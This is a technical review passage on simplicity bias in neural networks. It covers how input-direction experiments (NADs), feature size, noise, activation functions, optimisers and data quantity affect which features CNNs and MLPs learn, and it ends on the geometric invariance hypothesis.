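For class A the score is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so feature a supplies 80% of it. This calculation doesn't depend on the directions of the features in input space. Those directions also can't affect an MLP trained by plain gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights. Rotating only one channel is still a rotation of the whole input, so the symmetry argument from the first section applies.

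The MLP's boundary did stay fixed. The boundaries of ResNet-18 and LeNet tilted as the features moved to different directions.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a linear model multiplies feature a by a fixed factor m_a and feature b by m_b, and training then finds the maximum-margin separator for the rescaled features. The weights on the original features are in the ratio

m_a² : 0.5 m_b²

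In the eight-number pooling example, averaging kept 0.38 of the amplitude of a three-cycle wave and 0.92 of a one-cycle wave. If feature a lies along the three-cycle wave and feature b along the one-cycle wave, their weights are in the ratio 0.15 to 0.43, so b gets almost three times as much weight as a despite its smaller margin. If the features trade places, a gets almost twelve times as much weight as b. The calculation leaves out noise and everything nonlinear, so it illustrates the tilt but can't predict its size in ResNet-18.

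### Photographs with a linear fourth channel

For the main experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five and trained networks to tell the groups apart. Each of the 50,000 training images had three colour channels and a fourth channel from D(v). A network could therefore classify an image by the photograph or by the sign of v·x in the fourth channel. The researchers repeated the training with v set to different NADs, which are an architecture's input directions ranked by how strongly untrained networks respond to them.

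The linear rule classifies every image correctly, including new ones. Classifying by the photographs requires a much more complex rule. On the similar split that Nakkiran and colleagues used, linear classifiers did little better than chance, while a large CNN exceeded 90% accuracy. A network that relies on the photographs therefore uses the more complex rule and is also somewhat less accurate on new images.

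Putting the linear feature in its own channel avoids an ambiguity in the 2020 experiment, where Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues planted such a feature inside the training photographs. The ordinary photographs they used for testing can have a much larger component along the planted direction, and that component doesn't help predict their class. Low accuracy could therefore mean either that the network had learned little about the photographs, or that it had learned both rules and the large component outweighed what it had learned about the photographs.

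In 2021 the researchers could test each group of channels alone by setting the other group to zero. This test can detect weak reliance that measuring accuracy after shuffling misses, because if a blank photograph contributes nothing to the score, even a tiny contribution from the fourth channel decides the answer.

The test can still miss a network's slight use of the fourth channel. If a blank photograph pushes the score towards one class, the network may assign every image to that class. Zeroing the fourth channel puts v·x exactly on the threshold, which is neutral, but it also removes noise that was present in every training image.

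### What the networks used

The MLP relied on the linear feature for every direction v. LeNet and ResNet-18 relied on it when v was one of their early NADs, and on the photographs when v was a late one. They rarely combined the two.

Moving v from an early NAD to a late one only rotates the data in the fourth channel, so a measure of simplicity that ignores direction cannot explain the switch. These CNNs are a counterexample to the conjecture if it is a universal law about flat and curved boundaries and if the CNNs could have learned the linear rule from these data.

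The symmetry argument already implies that the MLP's choice can't depend on v, so the experiment adds only that the MLP chooses the linear feature. This agrees with the conjecture, but MLPs are worse than CNNs at classifying photographs. An MLP might use the linear feature because that feature is simple or because the alternative is unusually hard for an MLP.

The result also separates two ideas that extreme simplicity bias combines: that a network uses a single feature and ignores the others, and that it picks the simplest feature. The CNNs in this experiment mostly used one source of information at a time, as Shah and colleagues had found in 2020, but for late NADs they used the complex one.

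### Noise, random starts and repetition

The researchers chose the noise levels to make the switch clear, with σ = 3 for the MLP and ResNet-18 and σ = 1 for LeNet. In the linear model of pooling from the previous section, the learning speed depends on m²/σ², where m is the strength of the response along v. Tripling σ therefore slows learning as much as choosing a direction v with a third of the response. With less noise, a CNN would probably keep using the linear feature for later NADs, and with none it might never switch. The NAD at which a network switches therefore depends on the noise level as well as the architecture.

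The noise was far larger than the signal, and it may be necessary for the switch to the complex rule. But the linear feature was still usable at that noise level. ResNet-18 used it when it lay along an early NAD, and the MLP used it in every direction. The noise therefore can't explain why the switch depends on direction.

The experiment used three random starts, enough to show a large difference between the first and last NADs but too few to show how often networks near the switch use both features.

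The most serious limitation is that the data are artificial. FlyScholarsCS reviewed the NAD research in May 2021, in a post that also describes a linear channel added to CIFAR-10. The reviewer wrote that the finding "tempers the conventional wisdom" about simplicity, but questioned what a bias towards certain linear features means for real problems. Real features seldom lie along a single late NAD, and real images don't come with a channel of static. The experiment shows that exceptions are possible, but not how common they are.

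The closest thing to a replication is a 2024 experiment by Movahedi and colleagues, who set a linear feature against one made of two concentric circles. They trained each network five times and reported a similar but gradual switch, with the networks relying more on the circles as the linear feature moved to directions with weaker responses. This suggests that the 2021 switch was abrupt partly because of the chosen noise levels. The experiment is not fully independent, because Moosavi-Dezfooli co-authored both papers and Movahedi and colleagues built on the 2020 code and training settings. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a paper on recognising and addressing underspecification, cites the 2021 paper, but Movahedi and colleagues do not.

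### Why the CNNs did not use the linear rule

A CNN might fail to use a linear rule that solves its task because it can't represent the rule, because gradient descent doesn't find it, or because the network learns it and then stops using it. Only some of these count as choosing a complex rule over a simple one.

The 2020 experiments make the first explanation unlikely for ResNet-18. With σ = 3, the level used again in 2021, the network learned the linear rule for both early and late NADs once it had enough examples.

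LeNet is a weaker counterexample than ResNet-18. It failed on a few wave patterns even without noise. FlyScholarsCS suggested that pooling may have destroyed the signal, because LeNet was the only network that did not fit its training set almost perfectly. But when the noise was low enough, LeNet reached almost 100% test accuracy for every NAD. Its failures at higher noise could come from lost information, slow learning or both.

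Gradient descent can also find the rule, but for late NADs it needs more steps and more examples. ResNet-18 failed on late NADs with 10,000 examples in 2020, and the 2021 training set had 50,000. If 50,000 were still too few, ResNet-18 could not have learned a usable linear rule, and using the photographs was the only way to do well on new images. The 2020 results show that some number of examples is enough, so it is plausible that ResNet-18 could have learned either rule, but they don't show that 50,000 is enough. The best control would be to train the same network on the fourth channel alone, with the same number of images and the same noise.

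Testing the remaining explanation requires evidence from during training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had proposed in 2020 that a CNN starts by fitting its data with the early NADs and uses later ones only if errors remain. They based this on the photographs with a planted feature, reporting that accuracy on ordinary photographs rose gradually as they moved the planted feature from the first NAD to the last. They argued that the network must have been learning more and more of the photographs' own features before it reached the planted one.

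That is a reasonable interpretation, although a network that learned both features at once and weighted them differently could produce a similar curve. If the proposal is right, the CNNs in the 2021 experiment never learned the late linear feature, because the photographs had already reduced the loss and left little pressure to learn anything else. They would not have learned the feature and then discarded it. Testing each group of channels at regular intervals during training would check this directly.

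A race of this kind can also explain why the networks hardly ever combined the two sources. In a network with several layers, the response to a feature is a product of weights, and a product that starts small grows roughly in proportion to its current size. Suppose the responses to two features both start at 0.001, and the first grows at twice the rate of the second. By the time the first reaches 1, the second has reached only about 0.03. If training then slows because the loss is low, the first response stays about thirty times as large as the second. This example is not a measurement of ResNet-18, but it shows that a network can use one feature almost exclusively even if nothing in training suppresses the other.

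The race cannot fully explain the result, because learning to classify the photographs probably did not remove all of the loss. If a CNN classifies a little over 90% of new photographs correctly, some training photographs will also be hard for it to classify. The linear feature would have identified the correct class for those, yet networks trained with late NADs made almost no use of it. They may have memorised the hard photographs instead. Shah and colleagues saw the reverse in 2020, when MLPs memorised the examples that a noisy linear feature got wrong and did not learn the more complex slabs. In both cases, memorising the exceptions was apparently easier for the network than learning another general rule.

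### Is a linear rule always simple for a CNN?

The natural defence of the conjecture is that "simple" should mean simple for the network. To use a flat boundary along a late NAD, ResNet-18 has to set its filters precisely, because pooling would otherwise weaken the signal or mix it with noise. It can recognise many objects from edges and textures that its filters detect easily. On this view, the photographs were the simpler option for a CNN, even though the flat boundary looks simple on paper.

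Research on untrained networks supports the idea that architecture matters. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues treat learning as a Bayesian process in which the architecture determines how probable each function is before training, and the data then favour the functions that fit. For simple yes-or-no functions, combining the two accurately predicted which functions SGD-trained networks would learn.

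This account attributes the choice in the 2021 experiment to how probable each rule was before training, since both rules can fit the training images if the network memorises a few hard photographs. The linear rule could be improbable because, by the Markov bound from the previous section, few random networks have a steep slope along a late NAD. This doesn't contradict the bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, which limits the probability of complex functions but allows a simple function to be rare. Testing this explanation would require estimating the probabilities of both rules for ResNet-18.

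*Neural Redshift* (2024) goes further and argues that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias. It examines networks with random weights and attributes the bias to components such as ReLUs, residual (skip) connections and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs. According to the paper, researchers can build architectures biased towards any chosen level of complexity. If so, familiar networks favour simple functions because of how people happen to build them.

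If defenders of the conjecture redefine "simple" to mean whatever a given network ends up learning, the conjecture becomes true by definition and predicts nothing. To avoid this, they need a measure of simplicity that they can calculate before they see what the network learns.

NADs partly meet this requirement. Researchers can compute them from random weights, and in 2021 the NADs correctly predicted that a CNN would use a linear feature along an early direction more readily than one along a late direction. But NADs only rank directions. The rule for recognising photographs depends on many directions in a nonlinear way, so the ranking does not include it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could not have predicted from the NADs alone whether the switch would occur, or where.

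Defining simplicity relative to the network also gives up much of the original conjecture's usefulness, which was to let people predict a network's behaviour from the shape of the available rules. The 2021 result showed that knowing a rule is linear is not enough to predict whether a CNN will use it. For an MLP with no preferred directions, shape can still predict much of the behaviour, although the size of a feature also matters.

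*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separates a feature's predictivity, which is how well it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how readily a model extracts it. In the 2021 experiment, the linear feature's predictivity and geometric simplicity stayed the same for every v, and only its availability changed. These terms describe the result without calling a flat boundary complex, and they leave open how much of a feature's availability comes from its simplicity and how much from other properties.

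### Why CNNs used the digits in 2020

The CNNs that Shah and colleagues trained on MNIST-CIFAR ignored the photographs, whereas the 2021 CNNs could use photographs and ignore a linear feature. The main results are compatible if we take direction into account:

| Data | Where the simple feature lies | MLP uses | CNNs use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear coordinate and 5-slabs (LMS-5) | a random direction | linear coordinate | linear coordinate |
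| MNIST-CIFAR | the shape of the digit | digit | digit |
| Photographs and D(v) | an early NAD | linear feature | linear feature |
| Photographs and D(v) | a late NAD | linear feature | photographs |

On LMS-5, networks relied on the simpler feature, probably because the random rotation gave neither the linear coordinate nor the slabs a consistent advantage from direction.

The likely explanation for MNIST-CIFAR is that CNNs respond strongly to the digits. A 0 and a 1 differ in broad strokes on a plain background, so they have a large low-frequency component. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues noted that the NADs of most CNNs seem to lie mainly at low spatial frequencies. If so, the digits were both simpler than the photographs and easy for the CNNs to detect. They also had very little noise, whereas in the fourth-channel experiment the noise was far larger than the signal.

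The low-frequency explanation is an inference from separate experiments. It may not apply equally to all four CNNs that relied on the digits, because the NADs of one of them, DenseNet-121, do not run in order from low to high frequency. The photograph tasks also differed, since a network had to tell automobiles from trucks in 2020 and one group of five classes from another in 2021.

Movahedi and colleagues similarly concluded from their own experiment that networks favour the simpler feature when the architecture responds about equally to both. A direct test on MNIST-CIFAR would move the digits into a CNN's late NADs without changing the distances between them, and leave the photographs unchanged. If the explanation is right, the CNN should start to use the photographs. The test would need the control that FlyScholarsCS proposed for the reversed CIFAR-10 images, because rearranging the components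 also breaks up the digits' strokes.

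## 2021 to 2026: other properties that decide which feature is used

In the 2021 experiment, moving a linear feature to another input direction changed whether CNNs used it, although its shape stayed the same. Researchers have also changed which feature a network uses by resizing a feature, or by changing the network's activation function or optimiser.

### What an untrained network already represents

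Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined whether these preferences come from the random starting weights. They generated images of a single object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and passed them through two untrained CNNs, AlexNet and ResNet-50. They then trained linear classifiers to decode each property from the activations in the networks' upper layers. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

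Next they trained the networks on images in which two properties each determined the label. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture, in both architectures. In some layers of AlexNet, the weaker property had become harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. This is only indirect evidence of which property a network uses, since a network can represent a property without using it.

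One experiment directly measured which feature an MLP with 32-bit inputs used. A parity rule on 16 of the bits, which no linear classifier can compute, predicted the label 90% of the time. The network preferred a linear rule on the other 16 bits even when that rule was right only 80% of the time.

The MLP result agrees with the conjecture. The image results suggest replacing the conjecture's notion of simplicity with a measure of how easily a linear classifier can decode a feature from the untrained network. Unlike NADs, this measure also covers nonlinear features such as an object's shape. Before any training, researchers could therefore use it to compare the photographs with the linear channel in the 2021 experiment.

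### Cues that fill more of parameter space

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images of a simple object whose colour, size, shape and orientation each determined which of three classes it belonged to. Each of these features, which they call cues, therefore predicted the class equally well. They then tested the networks on every combination of cues. A network that uses only colour scores 100% on these test images if colour defines the correct answer, and 33.3% if another cue does.

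An MLP and a vision transformer showed this pattern. ResNet20, a CNN, also relied most on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated completely.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues started from ResNet20 networks that already used a particular cue. They perturbed the weights by increasing amounts, retrained on the ambiguous images, and recorded how large the perturbation had to be before the retrained network stopped using its original cue. They call this perturbation size the size of the cue's basin of attraction. They also estimated each cue's complexity from the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn it with under 1% training error.

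| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank in ResNet20's preference | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favor simple cues because more settings of the weights implement them. They rely on the bound from Valle Pérez and colleagues, but that bound still allows a given simple function to be rare. The basin sizes are also only a rough measure of volume, and they reverse the order of the size and shape cues.

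In this account, networks still prefer simple features, but a feature's simplicity depends on the size of the network needed to learn it rather than on the shape of the boundary. ResNet20 did not rely exclusively on colour, which also limits the extreme version of the conjecture.

Scimeca and colleagues concluded that the order depends on the cues, not the architecture, but the fourth-channel experiment shows that this can't hold for every feature. Colour may be an easy case because all of an object's pixels share it, so a network can detect it with or without pooling.

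### Signal strength and noise

A feature's size in the image can matter more than its type. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, trained ResNet-18 on images that each contained two items, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, either of which identified the class. They then combined items from different classes and counted how often the network predicted each item's class.

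The more pixels an item covered, the more the network preferred it. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest items, the order of preference reversed, whether the items represented colours, shapes or textures. Noise reduced the preference. The network relied less on the blue circle when its hue varied more, when it looked more like another class's green circle, or when it was missing from some training images.

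These results seem to conflict with the preference for colour in the two earlier studies, where colour and shape belonged to the same object and so covered the same pixels. Wolff and Wolff suggest a way to reconcile them in a separate discussion of texture, where they argue that a shape's signal grows with the length of its outline and a texture's signal grows with its area. The same argument would give colour an advantage over shape.

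They also showed that test images can create an apparent preference. In a standard test, each image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the texture fills the whole background. ResNet-50 chose the shape in 21.4% of the cases where it chose either the shape or the texture. Without retraining, masking the background raised this to 66.3%, and shrinking the object to half size as well raised it to 87.7%.

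The conjecture does not cover the size or noisiness of a feature, so these findings limit how far it can predict a network's behaviour. They don't contradict it, because Wolff and Wolff did not compare a flat boundary with a curved one.

### Evidence from unlearnable data

Some evidence comes from what researchers call unlearnable data, which is meant to stop companies from training on people's images without permission. The owner adds a faint pattern to each image before publishing it. A network trained on the altered images learns the pattern and then fails on ordinary photographs.

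In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on only the patterns that these attacks add to training images. Across the methods they examined, the classifiers fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the patterns, compared with 49.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. They then generated linearly separable patterns from random numbers. Adding these to the training images cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 94.69% to 13.54%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The conjecture predicts that the network would use these linearly separable patterns, which were too faint for people to notice.

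One test by Yu and colleagues counts against their conclusion that linear separability is enough for such an attack to work. Their patterns consisted of 8-by-8 patches of identical pixels. When they gave each pixel its own value instead, the networks still learned to classify the photographs.

One likely reason is that training randomly shifted and flipped the images. A shift of one pixel leaves most of a patch in place but misaligns pixel-by-pixel noise, so the shifted patterns may no longer have been linearly separable. Pooling could also contribute, because averaging neighbouring pixels weakens independent values much more than patches. The test shows that a linear pattern isn't always enough, but it is therefore weaker evidence against the conjecture than the 2021 experiment.

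A feature doesn't have to be linearly separable for a network to use it, either. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested autoregressive noise, in which each pixel depends on its neighbours. Logistic regression reached only 39.58% training accuracy on this noise, less than on the photographs, yet a two-layer CNN can separate it. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs with this noise added scored 13.77% on photographs without it.

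They also tried to repair the altered images by training a linear classifier on them and removing the directions it used. This worked well for two linearly separable patterns but not for autoregressive noise:

| Pattern added to training images | Linear classifier's accuracy on the pattern | ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs | ResNet-18 after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' patches | 100% | 25.75% | 87.99% |
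| One random pattern per class | 100% | 10.03% | 90.37% |
| Autoregressive noise | 39.58% | 13.77% | 13.03% |

A sliding filter makes autoregressive noise easy to recognise. Each pixel is a fixed weighted sum of nearby pixels, and the weights depend on the class. The starting values are random, so two patterns from one class can look entirely different. In one dimension, with two neighbours, the rule is

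xₜ = β₁xₜ₋₁ + β₂xₜ₋₂

A filter with weights (−β₂, −β₁, 1) computes xₜ − β₁xₜ₋₁ − β₂xₜ₋₂. The result is zero at every position for this class and usually nonzero for other classes.

A four-pixel example shows why a linear classifier fails. In class A, each pixel equals the one before it, which gives (1, 1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, −1, −1). In class B, each pixel is the negative of the one before it, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1) or (−1, 1, −1, 1). A linear score w·x + b averages to b over a pattern and its negative. Classifying all four patterns correctly would therefore require b to be positive for class A and negative for class B.

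The filter (−1, 1), followed by a ReLU and averaging, gives 0 for both class A patterns and either 2/3 or 4/3 for class B. One threshold then separates the classes, and the network has to learn only two filter weights. The three-pixel example in the first section is the reverse case, where a flat boundary existed but a filter with pooling could not detect the difference.

A linear classifier fits the photographs better than the autoregressive noise, yet ResNet-18 relied on the noise. This result is not a direct counterexample to the conjecture, because no flat boundary could solve the task, but it shows that linear separability is a poor measure of simplicity for a CNN. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that "simple" describes effective patterns better than "linearly separable". Scimeca and colleagues' measure would fit this suggestion, since two layers are enough to learn the noise.

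The same experiments complicate the claim that networks learn simple rules first. With autoregressive noise, ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary photographs peaked early in training and then fell to chance. This also happened when all images of a class shared one random pattern, which a linear rule can detect. Here the network learned something about the photographs before relying on a perfectly linear feature. But the features it learned early may also have been nearly linear, since a linear classifier can fit about half of the photographs.

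### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann and three new co-authors, measures how a feature's predictivity trades off against its availability. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden values, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s. Each value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label, so ρ increases with μ, and μ = 1.28 gives ρ = 0.9.

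The researchers embedded the two values in a 100-dimensional input:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

The vectors w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α sets the size of each feature. In the main experiment, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut was no more predictive. The researchers made the shortcut larger relative to the core feature by raising α_s/α_c. The best boundary for either feature alone is flat, so the conjecture does not favour one over the other.

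They tested trained MLPs on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. A score from −1 to 1 measured how much more closely a network's answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. They subtracted the score of the statistically optimal linear classifier, because the two features were correlated and some use of the shortcut was justified.

When both features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the larger one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. In one case, the network's score exceeded the optimal one by 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased when the shortcut was 64 times larger than the core feature and predictivity was 0.85.

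Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than linear ones. A linear network can compensate for a feature that is 64 times larger by making that feature's weight 64 times smaller. Because the classes overlap in these data, a single linear rule minimizes the usual loss, and that rule includes this correction. A ReLU network could compute the same rule, but training produced a different one.

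The paper also uses the neural tangent kernel to derive the direction of the bias for very wide two-layer ReLU networks. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ. A feature with a predictivity of 0.7 has μ = 0.52, so it overtakes one with a predictivity of 0.9 once its α is about 2.4 times as large. The proof uses an approximate kernel and assumes little variation within each class. The difference between the features first appears in a ninth-order derivative, so the result is little help in predicting how large the bias will be.

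The researchers found similar effects in images. When one shape was four times larger than the other, ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. On photographs of birds, the network relied too heavily on the background. Removing the background's colour, or parts of the background itself, made the network better at recognising birds in unexpected surroundings.

In further experiments, the researchers made a feature harder to recover by passing it through random nonlinear layers, and found that networks favoured the more direct feature. The framework therefore keeps the conjecture in a narrower form, in which geometric simplicity is one source of availability, alongside size.

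Availability is harder to separate from predictivity when researchers measure it than when they set it themselves. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimated availability from a network's tangent kernel and found that it rose as the shortcut became more closely correlated with the correct label. When the data contained several shortcuts, the measure could miss one that the network learned after another.

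### Activation function and optimiser

The network's design can also change which feature it uses. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributed much of the usual simplicity bias to ReLUs. Teney, Jiang and colleagues followed up in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by learning new activation functions. They defined each function by the heights of about 50 points joined by straight lines. They repeatedly trained new networks with the function held fixed, then adjusted it to improve accuracy on separate validation data.

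On images combining an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, an ordinary ReLU MLP used only the digit. When only the photograph predicted the label, its accuracy was about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. An activation function learned for the photographs made the network rely more on them, and one learned for the digits made it rely more on the digits.

The method used validation data to determine which half to favour, so the network did not shift to the photographs by itself. The shift also depended on stopping training early, because with enough training the network again relied mainly on the digits.

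Changing the activation function helped most when the correct rule had a repeating pattern. On 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, average accuracy rose from 19.9% with ReLUs to 61.5% with one activation function learned on all the tasks together. On ordinary image classification, the learned functions were barely better than ReLUs. Teney and colleagues conclude that SGD does not inevitably produce simplicity bias. Their results therefore limit the conjecture to certain kinds of network, although the return to digits suggests that training also contributes to the bias.

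Optimisers affect the choice by changing how quickly a network learns strong and weak features. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon. Muon treats the gradient for each weight matrix as a sum of components and gives them all the same strength:

G = USVᵀ is replaced by UVᵀ

In a two-layer linear network that starts with small weights, gradient descent learns a component of strength s in time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon takes time proportional to √s. If two components have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one. Simplified Muon makes equal progress on both, so it learns the weaker one in half the time it needs for the stronger one.

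The researchers then trained a CNN on MNIST digits with one bright pixel added at a location that identified the class. At test time, they moved the pixel to the location for a different digit. The SGD-trained network relied more on the digit, while the Muon-trained network relied more on the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter in training, the SGD-trained network lost its advantage in recognising digits without the pixel, and the Muon-trained network did better.

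The pixel is a perfect linear feature, so the SGD result conflicts with a strict reading of the conjecture. The exception is mild, because a linear classifier can also recognise most digits and a single pixel is a small signal. The comparison between optimisers is more informative because the architecture and data were the same. It limits the conjecture by showing that a feature's strength and the optimiser can together determine which feature the network uses.

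Earlier papers had argued that networks trained with SGD rely more on misleading features than those trained with Adam or Muon, because of SGD's simplicity bias. Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD could outperform both, measured by the best accuracy on digits that each reached during training. However, switching optimisers made no difference to the MLPs that Shah and colleagues and Yunis trained.

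### The amount of data

Marty and colleagues propose that a network's choice depends on how much data it has. They treat learning as compression: a good rule lets someone describe the training labels in few bits, but describing the rule also takes bits. For N training examples, the cost of a rule p is

L(p) + N·D(p)

L(p) is the length of the rule's description. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label caused by the rule's imperfect predictions. The description length is fixed, so it matters most when data are scarce, while the total number of extra bits grows with every example.

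Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.20 extra bits per label, while a complex rule takes 1,100 bits and uses 0.05 extra bits per label. With N examples, the complex rule gives a shorter total description when 0.15N exceeds 1,000, at about 6,700 examples. If the two rules predict equally well, the simpler one gives a shorter total description for any amount of data.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and the digit's shape was more complex. A column of pixels at the edge of each image carried one of many watermark patterns, which were highly predictive but took a lot of data to learn. Marty and colleagues report that the networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. More data can therefore help a network abandon a simple shortcut,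 but even more data can lead it to rely on a complex clue that fails under new conditions.

This theory replaces geometric simplicity with description length, so its predictions depend on how one measures length. In the noisy dataset from Shah and colleagues, the linear coordinate left the label undecided for 10% of the examples. Encoding the labels with that coordinate therefore takes about 0.1 extra bits per label, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. A 7-slab rule needs six thresholds instead of one, which might add 50 bits to its description. An ideal compressor would therefore switch to a slab after about 500 examples, but the MLPs never did. The theory can accommodate this because it defines length relative to the learning algorithm, so a rule that is short on paper can still be long for an MLP.

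The same reasoning leads to a testable prediction for the fourth-channel experiment, where the linear rule is more accurate. If ResNet-18 can learn a linear rule along a late NAD but needs many images to do so, enough additional training images should make it switch from the photographs to the linear channel.

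## 2024 to 2025: the finding extended to curved boundaries

The work on NADs dealt with linear features. Movahedi and colleagues asked whether direction matters in the same way when the correct boundary is curved. In their starting example, the two classes form concentric circles in a high-dimensional space. Both circles lie in the plane of two perpendicular directions, u₁ and u₂, and every other direction contains only Gaussian noise.

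A wide enough MLP with a single hidden layer learns the circular boundary whichever plane contains the circles. ResNet-18 is much larger, but when the plane was chosen at random, it rarely classified more than 50% of new examples correctly, which is chance level.

Movahedi and colleagues then chose the plane deliberately. ResNet-18 learned the circular boundary from every random start when u₁ and u₂ were both among the directions it favours. When the researchers moved only u₂ to a disfavoured direction, the network fitted its training examples using noise and failed on new ones.

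A single bad direction is enough to prevent a circular boundary, because a network's score changes fastest at right angles to its boundary. On a circle, that direction is u₁ at some points and u₂ at others, so the network has to respond to both. A network that responded only to u₁ could still beat chance. If the outer circle had twice the radius of the inner one, two-thirds of it would lie beyond the inner circle's range along u₁, and thresholds at the two ends of that range would classify 83% of examples correctly. The resulting boundary would be two parallel flat surfaces instead of a circle.

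A random plane is hard for a similar reason. If a network responded to only 1% of all directions, it would detect only about a tenth of the length of a random unit vector. The circles would then appear about ten times smaller, while the noise in those directions would keep its full size.

### Average geometry and its rate of change

Movahedi and colleagues explain the example with the gradient covariance from the NAD research, which they rename the average geometry and follow through training:

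Gᵗ = E[ggᵀ], where g = ∇ₓf(x)

The average is over networks trained for time t from different random starts and over Gaussian inputs x. As before, uᵀGᵗu is the average squared slope along u. G without a superscript is the matrix before training, and its leading eigenvectors are the first NADs.

In the paper, "curvature" means how the loss bends as the input moves, not how the decision boundary bends. Once a network fits its data, this curvature depends mainly on ggᵀ.

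The rate of change of G follows from the product rule, with a dot for change over time:

Δ = E[ġgᵀ + gġᵀ]

Movahedi and colleagues prove two theorems about Δ at the first instant of training. For both, they use the squared loss and treat gradient descent as a continuous process with infinitely small steps. Let S = Σxxᵀ, summed over the training inputs. If the inputs have mean zero, S is their covariance up to a constant factor.

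- For an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Δ becomes proportional to S as the layer and the input dimension grow.
- For a CNN with one layer of filters, no nonlinearity and global average pooling, Δ becomes proportional to GSG as the number of filters grows.

A simpler model shows where these formulas come from. Let a fixed symmetric matrix M stand for the architecture, and let training adjust only the weights θ:

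f(x) = θ·(Mx)

The input gradient is g = Mθ. If the starting weights are independent with mean zero and variance 1, then G = M². With the loss ½(y − f(x))² for each example, the weights move at the rate θ̇ = Σ(y − f(x))Mx. The slope therefore changes at the rate

ġ = Mθ̇ = G Σ(y − f(x))x

Each example's influence on the slope passes through M twice, once when it updates the weights and once when the new weights act on the input. To get Δ, multiply by gᵀ and average over the starting weights. The label terms disappear because g averages to zero. Since f(x) = x·g, the remaining terms give

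Δ = −2GSG

One factor of G comes from learning and the other from the slope the network already had. If the architecture treats all directions alike, M and G are both the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to −2S.

The networks in the theorems are more complicated, but the complications matter less as the networks grow. The many filters of the linear CNN act like a single filter, because random differences in how fast they learn average out. In the ReLU network, a training example can change the slope at another input only through units that are active on both. Two unrelated inputs in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, so the weights of the units active on both are distributed nearly evenly in all directions. The ReLUs therefore only multiply the result by a constant.

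The constant is negative in both theorems, as in the simple model. At the first instant, training reduces the network's arbitrary responses to the training images, so the average slope shrinks where the data vary most. The theorems do not describe the growth of new, useful slopes. In the simple model, the labels add ηGΣyx to the slope in one step of size η. If the labels are random signs, the outer product of this addition with itself averages to η²GSG. The growth then follows the same matrix with a positive sign, but only at second order in η.

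Movahedi and colleagues also prove that for any network trained on the squared loss whose last layer has independent Gaussian weights with mean zero, the labels initially have no effect on Δ. So the first change in G depends on the inputs and the architecture but not on the task.

Their separate theorem states that G is a multiple of the identity matrix in networks without pooling. This needs a small correction for CNNs, because pixels at the edge of an image can fall under fewer filter positions than pixels in the middle. If the three-pixel network from the first section had a separate output weight for each filter position instead of pooling, G would be proportional to diag(1, 2, 1). The exception matters less in large images, where most pixels are away from the edge.

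### The geometric invariance hypothesis

A two-dimensional case shows how strongly the formula GSG can favour one direction. Suppose that the data vary equally in both directions, so S is the identity matrix, and that an untrained network responds much more strongly to the first:

G = diag(1, 0.01), so GSG = diag(1, 0.0001)

The average squared slope is 100 times larger in the first direction and changes 10,000 times faster there. By the time the first entry of G has fallen from 1 to 0.9, the second has fallen only from 0.01 to 0.00999. For an MLP, G would be the identity and both entries would change equally.

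The data can compensate for the architecture if they vary much more along the second direction than along the first. With S = diag(1, 10,000), a 100-fold difference in standard deviation, both diagonal entries of GSG equal 1.

Movahedi and colleagues conjecture from the two theorems that Δ is roughly proportional to GSG at the start of training in any architecture. They go further with the geometric invariance hypothesis, which is that throughout training the average geometry changes only within the directions that dominate GSG and stays nearly fixed in directions where the untrained network responds weakly. Floros and colleagues summarise this hypothesis as the claim that NADs persist through training.

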